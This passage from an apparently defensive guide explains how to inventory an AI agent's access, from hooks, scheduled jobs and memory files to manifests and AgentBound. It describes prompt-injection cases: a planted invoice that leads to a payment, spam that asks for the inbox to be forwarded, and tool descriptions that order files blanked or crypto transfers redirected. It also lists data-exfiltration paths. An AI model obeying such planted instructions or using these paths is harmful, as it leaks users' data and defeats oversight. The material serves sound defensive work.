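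Some rules affect people who never agreed to them. In the extension for the code editor VS Code, a user can save a rule from the approval prompt to the project's shared file, where it applies to everyone on the project. Programs that launch an agent can also add rules. For example, according to Anthropic, Cowork supplies "allow" rules at launch that give each session access to its working folders.

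People forget standing rules because the only sign of one is that the agent no longer asks for permission. A commercial agent's permission screen is a reasonable place to start, but the reviewer should also read the settings files in every project, where they are available.

The office assistant's calendar rule is in the local settings file. The reviewer should copy its exact wording, because "approve calendar changes" might cover deleting events as well as moving them.

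### 6. Persistent hooks

A persistent hook remains after a session closes because it is an entry in a file that the software reads each time it starts. Claude Code also watches its settings files while it runs, so it usually picks up a new hook without a restart.

A list of tools omits hooks because the model doesn't call them. The software runs them when an event occurs, whether or not the model's context mentions them, so asking an agent what tools it has won't uncover its hooks.

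Anthropic describes five kinds of hook: a shell command, a web request, a call to an MCP tool, a prompt to a model, and a sub-agent. A web request hook sends details of the event that triggered it to an outside address, so a hook meant for logging can also send data out of the company. When a startup hook prints plain text, Claude Code adds that text to what the model reads, so the hook can also influence the agent's behaviour.

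Users, administrators, plugin makers and contributors to a shared project can all add hooks, and so can any program with permission to edit the settings files. Attackers have misused project settings to run commands at startup. Skills, which are saved instructions for a particular task, can have their own hooks. These hooks become active when the user or the model invokes the skill, and normally stay active for the rest of the session.

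In Claude Code, the `/hooks` menu shows where each hook comes from and the full text of what it runs. The reviewer should also read the skill and sub-agent files, because their hooks may not be active when the menu is open. If a hook runs a script, the reviewer needs to read the script and find out who can change it.

The office assistant's startup hook runs a script in the project folder. The assistant can edit files in that folder, so it could change what the hook runs the next time a session opens. The original list described the hook accurately but didn't show that the assistant could do this.

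### 7. Scheduled jobs

A scheduled job may be set up in the agent's own software, in the computer's operating system or on the vendor's servers. Turning off the scheduler in one of these places doesn't stop jobs in the others. Reviewers usually work during the day, so they miss jobs that run only at night.

Agents can create scheduled jobs themselves. According to Anthropic, Claude Code includes tools called CronCreate, CronList and CronDelete, named after cron, the traditional Unix scheduler. The inventory should therefore record whether a person or the agent created each job.

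Outside events can start an agent's work, just as a schedule can. If the user enables it when starting Claude Code, an MCP server can push chat messages or monitoring alerts into the session, and the agent can respond while the user is away. Some MCP servers can also run long jobs themselves, and Anthropic notes that a job on a remote server continues after the user exits. Both capabilities belong in the inventory alongside the scheduled jobs.

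The reviewer should check each scheduler and then search the logs for actions taken when nobody was working. Each of these actions should match a known job. The office assistant has only one such job, which runs every night and uses the employee's connectors.

### 8. Memory and instruction files

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps two kinds of text between sessions. People write instruction files, usually named `CLAUDE.md`, for an organisation, a project or themselves. The model writes notes, called auto memory, which is on by default in sessions on the user's own computer. Every session starts by loading the main instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the notes, whichever is shorter. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until a person or the model edits or deletes them.

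*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) gives a good reason to count text files as grants, even though a note can't open a mailbox and, like a prompt, doesn't change what the software allows. The survey, which covers 435 works, treats memory, permissions, credentials and triggers as parts of the same stored state, because any of them can shape or authorise what an agent does later. A saved preference, for example, can silently fill in the details of a tool call. If the office assistant's memory contains a note to copy a former contractor on invoices, the assistant may do so every month without asking again.

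A local memory file is easy to read, but many commercial agents keep memory on the vendor's servers, where users can see it only through a page in the product. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much these pages show in *FORGETMENOT*. In June and July 2026, they created free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika for two invented people. Each had about 83 personal details, with unusual values that an agent would be unlikely to guess.

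The researchers mentioned these details in ordinary conversations without asking the agents to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory. They looked for the details by reading the memory page, asking general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each detail separately.

On average, the separate questions drew out 21.2 percentage points more of the details than the memory pages showed. The products differed widely:

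- ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the details, while the three methods together found 80.7%.
- Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details, although the researchers found 33.7% and 39.8% of them.
- Claude's page showed 25.3%, against 31.3% found in total.

General questions revealed 19.0 percentage points less than separate questions, so an overseer can't rely on an agent's own summary of its memory.

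Some of the hidden details may have come from chat history that the products failed to delete, rather than from a hidden memory store. This is plausible because some products still disclosed details after the researchers deleted both the history and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. ChatGPT gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers and Copilot in 23.8%. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini in none, although Gemini disclosed some details in other tests. The test used two invented people on free accounts, so it can't establish precise rates for all users. Under either explanation, users couldn't see everything their agents could recall.

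Other people can add to an agent's memory too. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", the share of details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. A user who pastes in an email containing such phrases could cause the same thing, even if they ask only for a summary. An agent can also use another granted capability to send stored details to someone else. In a separate test with prompts meant to trigger leaks, Gemini emailed 71% of the details to an outside recipient at least once.

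In Claude Code, `/memory` lists the files and lets the user open them, and `/context all` shows which ones loaded at the start. `/context all` leaves out instruction files in subfolders, which load only when the agent works there. Instruction files can also import other files, which may import more, so a reviewer has to follow the imports. For memory on a vendor's servers, the reviewer should read the memory page and ask separate questions about sensitive subjects, such as customers, health and passwords.

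The office assistant's memory is a plain text file on the employee's computer, so the reviewer can read all of it.

### 9. Sub-agents

Anthropic says Claude Code's sub-agents inherit most of the main agent's tools. Those that run in the background lose some built-in tools but keep every MCP tool. If the main agent can send mail through an MCP server, its sub-agents normally can too, unless someone has restricted them. Anthropic also says the main agent can start a general-purpose sub-agent even when nobody has defined one, so a company may have sub-agents it didn't set up.

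A sub-agent can also have access that the main agent lacks. Its definition file can connect it to additional MCP servers and give it its own hooks and memory. A sub-agent with memory turned on automatically gets tools for reading, writing and editing files, even if it was designed to be read-only.

If the main agent is in a mode that skips some or all approval prompts, its sub-agents run in that mode too, even if their own definition files specify a stricter one. A reviewer who read only those files would think the sub-agents were safer than they are.

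Sub-agent definition files can be in the project, the user's home folder, a plugin or the organisation's managed settings. A user can also define a sub-agent when starting a session, and that definition is not saved to disk. Older versions of Claude Code had an `/agents` screen for browsing sub-agents, but the command now prints only a reminder to ask Claude or edit the files. The reviewer therefore has to open each folder and note how every sub-agent's access differs from the main agent's.

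The company has turned off sub-agents for the office assistant, so this step adds nothing to its inventory.

### The office assistant's completed inventory

The search adds one row to the original list, and it also shows where each grant is and who can change it.

| No. | Grant | Location | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail | Connection to the employee's mail account | Employee, administrator |
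| 2 | Send mail | Same connection as row 1 | Employee, administrator |
| 3 | Read and write a calendar | Connection to the employee's calendar | Employee, administrator |
| 4 | Read a shared drive | Connection to the company's drive | Employee, administrator, and colleagues who add files |
| 5 | Fetch web pages | Assistant's software | Vendor, administrator |
| 6 | Run shell commands, with network access, in one project folder | Assistant's software, with the folder named in its settings | Vendor, employee, administrator |
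| 7 | Startup hook | Employee's user settings, with a script in the project folder | Employee, the assistant, and anyone else who can edit the script |
| 8 | Nightly job | Assistant's own scheduler | Employee, the assistant |
| 9 | Memory file | Text file on the employee's computer | Employee, the assistant, and indirectly people whose text it reads |
| 10 | Saved rule for calendar changes | Project's local settings file | Employee |
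| 11 | Key to the customer database | File in the project folder | Developer who left it there, database administrator |

Each row also needs the date someone last checked it, because the assistant can change the grants in rows 7, 8 and 9 itself, and a colleague can widen the one in row 4 by saving a file. The table can't show what the search missed. The company can only estimate that by checking the inventory against the running assistant.

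## Working out what the grants allow together

Every row in the office assistant's completed inventory is accurate, but someone who reads it one row at a time could still misjudge the assistant. "Fetch web pages" can send information out as well as bring it in, because a web address can contain text. An assistant that has read the salary file on the shared drive could send a figure to a stranger by requesting a page with that figure in its address. Neither row shows this risk, because it comes from holding both grants.

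### Permission and effective authority

The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on object capabilities, an approach to security in which a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it. Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, defines permission as what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and authority as all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs.

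In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and a program called Bob does not. But Bob can send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file without having permission, and someone who checked only a list of permissions would wrongly conclude that Bob can't change the file.

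The same may be true of the office assistant's startup hook, whose script the assistant can edit. If the hook runs with the employee's full access to the computer, the assistant could use it to reach files anywhere on the disk, not just in the project folder. Rows 6 and 7 of the inventory are both correct, but neither lists the rest of the disk.

Authority also depends on how the surrounding programs behave. If Alice refused all of Bob's requests, Bob would keep the same permissions but have no authority over the file. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Miller's definitions using a small model programming language.

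### The confused deputy

An outsider with no access of their own can sometimes use an agent's authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file where it should write debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the customer's, and the compiler overwrote the records.

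Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, but no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

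An agent that reads strangers' messages while holding its user's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment. The payment service receives a valid credential but nothing showing that the request came from a stranger's email.

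Hardy's remedy works less well here. Tymshare's programmers knew which output belonged to whom, so they could have written code that used the right capability each time. The office assistant needs to read strangers' mail and to send replies, and a model decides when to do each. Capabilities would still limit the damage if someone misled the model.

When agents delegate, a limit on each agent doesn't impose the same limit on the whole task. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them.

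The inventory should therefore show whose text can reach the agent, in addition to what the agent can access. The office assistant can receive text from anyone who can email the employee or send a calendar invitation, whoever writes the web pages it fetches, and colleagues who save files to the shared drive.

### Drawing the graph

A reviewer can look for combinations systematically by drawing the grants as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows.

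1. Draw a point for the agent, each store of data it can reach, each way out of the company, each place where outsiders can put text, and each program that runs on the agent's behalf, such as a hook.
2. Draw an arrow wherever data or instructions can move from one point to another. Label it with the grant that allows this, and note any approval or filter on the way.
3. Follow the arrows from each private store to find where its data could end up. Then follow them from the outsiders' text to find what a stranger could influence.
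4. If the agent can reach something that gives it further access, such as a credential or a script it can edit, add the new arrows and search again. Stop when a search adds nothing.

The fourth step adds the customer database to the drawing as a new private store, because the assistant can read its key.

A graph like this overstates what the agent can do, because it includes everything the arrows permit, whether or not any program would behave that way. Miller explains why this is the right direction in which to be wrong. Call the effects that a program could eventually cause EA, for eventual authority. Call the estimate from the arrows alone TA, and call an estimate that also considers how some trusted programs behave BA. Then

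EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Nobody can practically calculate EA, since it depends on the behaviour of every program involved. TA is easy to calculate, and any effect missing from TA is also missing from EA, so a "no" from the graph is reliable. A "yes" means only "maybe".

BA removes some of the false alarms and keeps that guarantee. For example, if the company's mail server reliably blocks the assistant's messages to outside addresses, the reviewer can delete the arrow from mail to the outside world. Checking only current permissions is even easier than calculating TA, but it can give a false "no", as it did for Bob.

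### Counting the ways out

The original ten grants give the office assistant four private sources: mail, the calendar, the shared drive and the memory file. They also give it four outward channels:

- It can send an email.
- It can invite an outsider to a calendar event and put text in the description.
- It can request a web page with data in the address.
- It can upload data with a shell command.

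The assistant can copy text from any source into any channel, so the number of paths is the number of sources times the number of channels.

| Situation | Private sources | Outward channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten listed grants | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The same grants and the database key | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| The key remains, but the company removes web requests and the shell's access to outside networks | 5 | 2 | 10 |

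The last row holds only if the shell can still reach the company's internal network, where the database is. If the company cut the shell off from every network, eight paths would remain. The assistant couldn't query the database, but it could still email the key to someone else.

The saved rule for calendar changes removes the approval step from every path in the graph that ends in a calendar invitation, although the rule looks like the least risky item in the inventory.

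The count shows how many paths someone has to block or guard, but it doesn't measure risk. Cutting the paths from twenty to ten doesn't halve the risk, because the assistant could still email out every customer record. The count also leaves out harm that involves no leak, such as deleting events or altering customer records if the key allows it.

Agents do move data along paths like these. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models with several MCP servers connected at once and found that data crossed a boundary against policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases, depending on the model. How the data moved predicted violations better than the choice of model did. Warnings in the prompt cut the rate to as low as 0.3%, but their effect varied between models, so an overseer shouldn't delete an arrow just because the prompt warns against that transfer.

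### What no algorithm can decide

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that questions about access can be impossible to answer in general. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models access as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. If certain rights are in certain cells, a command can change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it.

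"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system of commands that change a table of access rights and every starting table, whether a given right can ever leak. The proof uses access rights to build a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's current position and state. The commands change the rights as the machine would change its tape, and a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

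Real computers have limited storage, so the question is decidable in principle. But even when no command can create anything, it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for problems that hard. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems where each command makes only one change, but they considered those systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, one of them in a proof about these simple systems, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

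Under the theorem, no single method can work out, for every system, who could gain access to what. It may still be possible to work this out for a particular case, or for a whole class of systems with simpler rules. People often take the theorem to mean that nobody can ever do so. Miller calls this a misunderstanding, and Harrison and colleagues had warned against it themselves.

The take-grant model is such a class, and researchers developed it in response to the theorem. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules for a graph in which arrows represent rights:

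- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and hold rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

If every point on the graph is a subject, one subject can obtain a right exactly when another already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, links the two. Graphs that include passive objects such as files need extra conditions, but the time a full test takes still grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Snyder also shows how to find the smallest number of subjects who would have to cooperate in a transfer. An overseer should worry more about a transfer that needs one careless participant than about one that needs four.

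The office assistant has eleven grants and no sub-agents, so a reviewer can search its graph by hand. The theorem matters more if agents can create other agents and pass on access under rules that anyone can extend. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping those rules simple.

*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) proves that no checker can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions whatever input it receives. So overseers shouldn't expect a scanner that can certify every agent's behaviour in advance. Software can still refuse a forbidden action when an agent requests it, because that doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

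For most real agents, arrows missing from the graph matter more than the theorems. A reviewer can safely use the graph to rule something out only if it includes everything the agent's tools can do, and some tools can do almost anything.

### Tools with no fixed list of actions

Permission to send mail covers one kind of action, while permission to run shell commands covers an unlimited number, because the shell runs whatever program the model writes. The same is true of other tools that execute code, and nearly true of a browser. Nobody can list every action these tools allow, and blocking one may achieve little if the agent can get the same result another way.

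In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. They then worked out which outcomes three coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations, and how many participants each outcome needed. A participant could be the agent, its user or a second model that reviews requests.

The agent OpenCode has a Plan mode that restricts its ordinary file-editing tool but keeps the shell. In this mode it could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal Build mode, and none of them needed the user's agreement. Plan mode in Google's Gemini CLI also removes the shell, and the number of outcomes there fell from 552 to 76.

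OpenAI's Codex has a mode called Full Access, which raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599 but removed the need for a reviewer's agreement on 279 of them. The agent could then bring about all 599 alone, compared with 53% of the possible outcomes before. These figures depend on which outcomes the researchers chose to list, and they describe what each mode allows, not how often an agent would do it. The modes can still be usefully compared, because the list was the same for all of them.

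Wei and Xiong also recommend listing outcomes instead of actions. They propose describing an agent's authority by its effects, such as the data it reads, the people it discloses data to, the things it changes and the money it spends, rather than by the interfaces it has permission to use. Their proposal is a formal model that they have not yet measured in use.

For a shell, an overseer can get most of the way by listing what surrounds it. The single entry in row 6 of the office assistant's inventory would become:

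| What to list | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Computers the shell can connect to | Any address on the internet and on the company's network, including the customer database |
| Files it can read or change | Everything in the project folder, including the script that the startup hook runs |
| Credentials it can read, and what each one opens | One key, which opens the customer database |

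For a browser, the overseer would also list the accounts it is signed in to. These lists are finite because the network, the disk and the accounts limit what the agent can reach, however inventive the model is. The lists are only as reliable as the controls behind them, so the entries should come from firewall rules and file permissions rather than from instructions in the prompt. The entry "any address on the internet" is short, but it means that nobody has limited which addresses the agent can reach.

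### Software that draws the graph

Drawing the graph by hand is practical for one assistant but not for hundreds. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads an agent's source code and draws the graph automatically. The graph's points are agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory, and controls such as approval steps. Its connections show which components belong together, which agent can call or hand work to what, and where data can flow.

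In one of their examples, a research agent can search the web but can't send email. It can hand work to an operations agent that can send email, subject to approval. Separate lists of each agent's capabilities would show nothing unusual, but the graph shows a path from the web to outgoing email with an approval step on it.

AgentFlow reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can become part of the instructions to that tool. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 agent projects from GitHub and found 4,357 risky paths in 238 of them (4.4%). The most common risk was sending data outside, which they found in 129 projects. The median analysis took 14.17 seconds.

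They then checked a sample of 100 reports by hand and found that 73 were correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but ended in something less harmful than AgentFlow reported, such as reading a file without changing it. They also inspected a sample of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most of these misses were caused by custom code and by tools that the program attaches while running. Because the graph can be incomplete in these ways, a clean result does not reliably rule out risk.

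The study also shows that a longer inventory isn't necessarily more useful. On a sample of 100 projects, a competing tool from Trusera listed 3,615 components but no connections between them. AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 connections, although it failed on two projects.

AgentFlow handles only Python programs built with one of five common frameworks, and it excludes finished products such as Claude Code, so a company that bought its office assistant couldn't use AgentFlow to analyse it. AgentFlow would probably also miss the database key, because a key left in a folder isn't part of the program's declared structure. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes several other analysers, including Agent Audit, which also works on Python programs but does look for credentials and read configuration files.

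AgentSecGraph, the tool in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), analysed 67 agent repositories containing 37,542 source files in 50.8 minutes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) considers how permissions held by different agents in a company might combine, which reviewing each agent separately would miss.

### Rules for dangerous combinations

An overseer without such a tool can start with a simple check for agents that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", as McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read.

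Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should operate only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

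The office assistant has all three properties. It reads strangers' mail and web pages, it can open the drive and the database, and it has four ways to send data out. Under Meta's rule it needs supervision, but nobody is there to supervise its nightly job. Meta acknowledges that background processes fit the rule poorly. It also cautions that people may approve requests blindly and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

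Because the rule applies to one session at a time, it can also miss attacks that pass through the memory file. Suppose the company splits the assistant's work so that one session reads web pages without access to private data, and the next handles private data without reading anything from outside. Each session satisfies the rule, but if the first saves a note containing an attacker's instructions, the second will load it. A reviewer should treat memory as untrusted input whenever an earlier session could have written to it after reading outside text.

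A reviewer can check for other dangerous pairs in the same way. The office assistant has at least three:

| Combination to look for | Rows | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit a file that another program runs automatically | 6 and 7 | A command that the assistant adds today runs when the next session opens |
| The agent can read a credential and has a tool that can use it | 6 and 11 | The assistant can open the customer database |
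| The agent runs unattended and can take an action without approval | 8 and 10 | The nightly job can send invitations to outsiders while the employee is asleep |

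## Recording the grants in a manifest

The search of the office assistant produced a list of eleven grants and notes on which are dangerous together. To keep using those results, a company needs to record them in a form that both people and software can check. A manifest is a structured file that lists what a component or agent may access. Every entry has the same labelled fields, so a program can find missing values, compare this month's file with last month's or, in some systems, refuse any access that the file doesn't list. A familiar example is the manifest in every Android app, which lists the permissions the app may use.

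### What a manifest contains

Proposals differ on which fields a manifest should include. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which each manifest would list the agent's identity and version, the data it can read, the places it can write to, the network addresses it can contact, and its tools and models. The manifest would also state which kinds of data may go where and which actions a person must confirm.

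Eight fields cover most of this for the office assistant:

- **Action:** what the assistant can do, in ordinary words.
- **Data:** what it can read or change.
- **Destination:** where information can end up.
- **Credential:** whose account or key it uses, but never the secret itself.
- **Expiry:** when the grant ends.
- **Approval:** whether a person has to agree first.
- **Owner:** who answers for the grant and can withdraw it.
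- **Source:** who or what added the grant.

In the file itself, the entry for the database key might look like this:

```yaml
- number: 11
  action: Open the customer database
  data: All customer records (ask whether the key can change them)
  destination: Database server on the company network
  credential: Key file in the project folder
  expiry: Unknown
  approval: None of its own
  owner: Database administrator
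  source: A developer left the key there for a script
```

A table is easier to read for the other ten.

| No. | Action | Data | Destination | Credential | Expiry | Approval | Owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail | Whole mailbox | Current session | Employee's mail account | None | None | Employee | Employee connected it |
| 2 | Send mail | Anything in the session | Any email address | Same as row 1 | None | Ask each time | Employee | Employee connected it |
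| 3 | Read and change the calendar | All events | Anyone invited | Employee's calendar account | None | None, because of row 10 | Employee | Employee connected it |
| 4 | Read the shared drive | Every file the employee can open | Current session | Employee's drive account | None | None | Administrator | Employee connected it |
| 5 | Fetch web pages | Text in the web address | Any website | None | None | None | Administrator | Vendor's default |
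| 6 | Run shell commands | Project folder | Any internet or company address | Any key in the folder | None | Ask each time | Employee | Vendor's default |
| 7 | Run a script at startup | Not yet checked | Not yet checked | Employee's computer account | None | None | Employee | Employee's settings |
| 8 | Run a job every night | Mail, calendar and drive | Same as rows 2 and 3 | Same as rows 1 to 4 | None | Same as for each action | Employee | Assistant's scheduler |
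| 9 | Keep notes | Anything from earlier sessions | Later sessions | None | None | None | Employee | Assistant writes them |
| 10 | Skip approval for calendar changes | Same as row 3 | Same as row 3 | None | None | None | Employee | Employee saved the rule |

Filling in the fields reveals problems that the shorter inventory didn't show. None of the ten grants has an end date, and nobody knows whether the key has one. Two fields in the startup script's entry are still unchecked, and a reviewer should assume the worst case for both until someone reads the script. The key has no approval step of its own. When the employee approves a shell command, the prompt may not make clear that the command will open the customer database.

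The manifest needs a version number as well as the date of each check. It should also include the dangerous combinations of grants, perhaps as a short list at the end, because no single entry can record them.

### Declared and enforced manifests

A declared manifest lists what an agent is allowed to do, but the agent can still do things the file leaves out. With an enforced manifest, software outside the model reads the file and blocks anything it doesn't list. The two can look identical, but an overseer can tell them apart by deleting an entry from a test copy, asking the agent to use that access, and checking whether the attempt is blocked.

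The difference changes what a mistake in the file does:

| | The manifest lists too much | The manifest lists too little |
|---|---|---|
| Declared only | Reviewers worry about access that the component doesn't use | The component has access that no reviewer knows about |
| Enforced | The component holds access that it doesn't need | A task fails, and somebody adds the missing entry |

Agent skills, which often contain scripts as well as instructions, mostly belong in the first row. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) contrasts them with Android apps and similar software, where permissions were enforced and researchers kept finding that developers asked for more than they needed. The one field in a skill that resembles a permission restricts nothing, so a skill can reach far more than it lists. Four proposals in the skill standard's repository would add fields for declaring details such as credentials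 and required permissions. These fields would help reviewers, but without enforcement a skill could still reach more than it declares.

Several research tools therefore compare a skill's declaration with its code. *SkillProbe* (2026) sorts the results into four classes: the two match, the skill declares too much, it declares too little, or it does both. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) makes a similar comparison across seven categories of capability. Six are fairly conventional, such as network and file access. The seventh covers instructions in ordinary language that steer the agent, which a list of system permissions would not include.

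A declaration can also be accurate when approved but wrong later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) discusses a "consent gap" between what a user approves and what the skill can do when it runs. The user approves a description at installation, and the skill can run in later sessions without further approval. A skill that can write files may also change the agent's behaviour in sessions where nobody uses that skill.

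*SkillGuard* (2026) adds enforcement. Each skill has a manifest modelled on Android's, and a separate policy sets the default permissions for the workspace. When the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard translates the call into a standard capability and checks it against the policy. This translation lets the same rules work in different agents, even if a tool is named "shell" in one and "terminal" in another.

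A manifest can only be enforced as precisely as its entries are written. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which an attacker's instruction in a GitHub issue returned to the agent through its stored conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send Slack messages, so sending retrieved information to the attacker's chosen recipient violated neither permission. An enforced list of allowed recipients would probably have blocked the message, which is a good reason to include a destination field as well as an action field.

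### AgentBound

The most fully tested enforced manifest for agents is AgentBound, a system for controlling MCP servers. Servers installed on a person's computer often run with all the privileges of the agent that started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious Google Maps server whose code replaces Google's address with an attacker's, a change that the tool's description doesn't reveal.

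AgentBound starts from a fixed vocabulary of capabilities. The researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from the literature and matched each to Android permissions. They compared the result with macOS's permission system, dropped phone-only entries, merged overlapping ones, and added desktop capabilities such as reading environment variables and using the clipboard. The final vocabulary has five groups: files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a miscellaneous group that includes location.

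The system works in four steps:

1. **Declare.** The server's developer writes a manifest with a short English description of the server's purpose and a list of capabilities from the vocabulary, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`.
2. **Narrow.** When the server first runs, the general capabilities become specific permissions. "Read files" becomes one folder, and "use the network" becomes one web address. The user has to agree to each permission. Developers can fill in details that never change, but details that vary between runs need consent every time.
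3. **Confine.** AgentBound starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that initially has no privileges. It then adds the approved folders and environment variables and sets a firewall to allow the approved addresses.
4. **Refuse.** If the agent asks for a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't declare, AgentBound aborts the run. If the server tries to reach an unapproved folder or address, the container blocks the attempt.

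Suppose an agent writes documentation using one server for files and another for web pages. An attacker changes a tool's description to instruct the model to blank each file after reading it and send the contents to a malicious site. Even if the model follows the instruction, the attack fails because the file server can only read the source code and the web server can only contact the documentation site.

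An overseer learns much more from a manifest that narrows each capability to a particular folder, variable or address than from one that lists only general capabilities. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and found that 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files. Capabilities this common do little to distinguish a safe server from a dangerous one.

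#### How accurate the generated manifests were

Few developers will write manifests if it takes much effort, so the researchers built a tool to generate them. One language model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, and a second model combines them. Running the tool on all 296 servers, once with AgentBound's vocabulary and once with Android's, cost $99.25.

The researchers sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers and reported that 80.9% were accurate. That figure corresponds to 17 developers who accepted the manifest and 4 who rejected it. Another 4 were still discussing it, and about three-quarters of the 96 never replied.

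Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of these servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or about 96%. This percentage makes the generator look better than it is, because most servers lack most capabilities and each camera or microphone it correctly leaves out counts as a match. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers (58%).

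Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the researcher had listed and the generator had missed. Yet no developer in the other test had reported a missing capability, so the absence of such reports is poor evidence that a manifest is complete. AgentBound would usually expose a missing capability by blocking a feature that needs it, but an inventory written with the same generator would not expose it.

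#### What AgentBound blocked

The researchers tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections and one malicious server of their own, which tried to steal login keys. AgentBound prevented attacks that needed a file, command or address outside the approved permissions. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation, plus a few hundred milliseconds at startup.

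AgentBound couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the granted permissions. In one attack, the description of a harmless clock tool included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an attacker's address. The payment server was allowed to make transfers, so only the recipient was wrong. AgentBound also failed to stop an attack on a database that the server legitimately used.

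In these experiments, a tester gave consent and presumably knew which permissions were sensible. The results therefore show that the container enforces good permission choices, but not that ordinary users make them.

AgentBound would cover fairly little for the office assistant, because the shell, startup hook, nightly job and saved rule aren't MCP servers. If the company rebuilt the shell as an MCP server, the assistant could still read the key inside the approved project folder, but it couldn't use the key to open the database unless someone had also approved the database's address.

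### MCP tool annotations

MCP has a simpler way to describe tools, with no enforcement. A server can attach annotations to each tool, including four yes-or-no hints about how it behaves. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them in a blog post by the protocol's maintainers:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
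| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes delete or overwrite things? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

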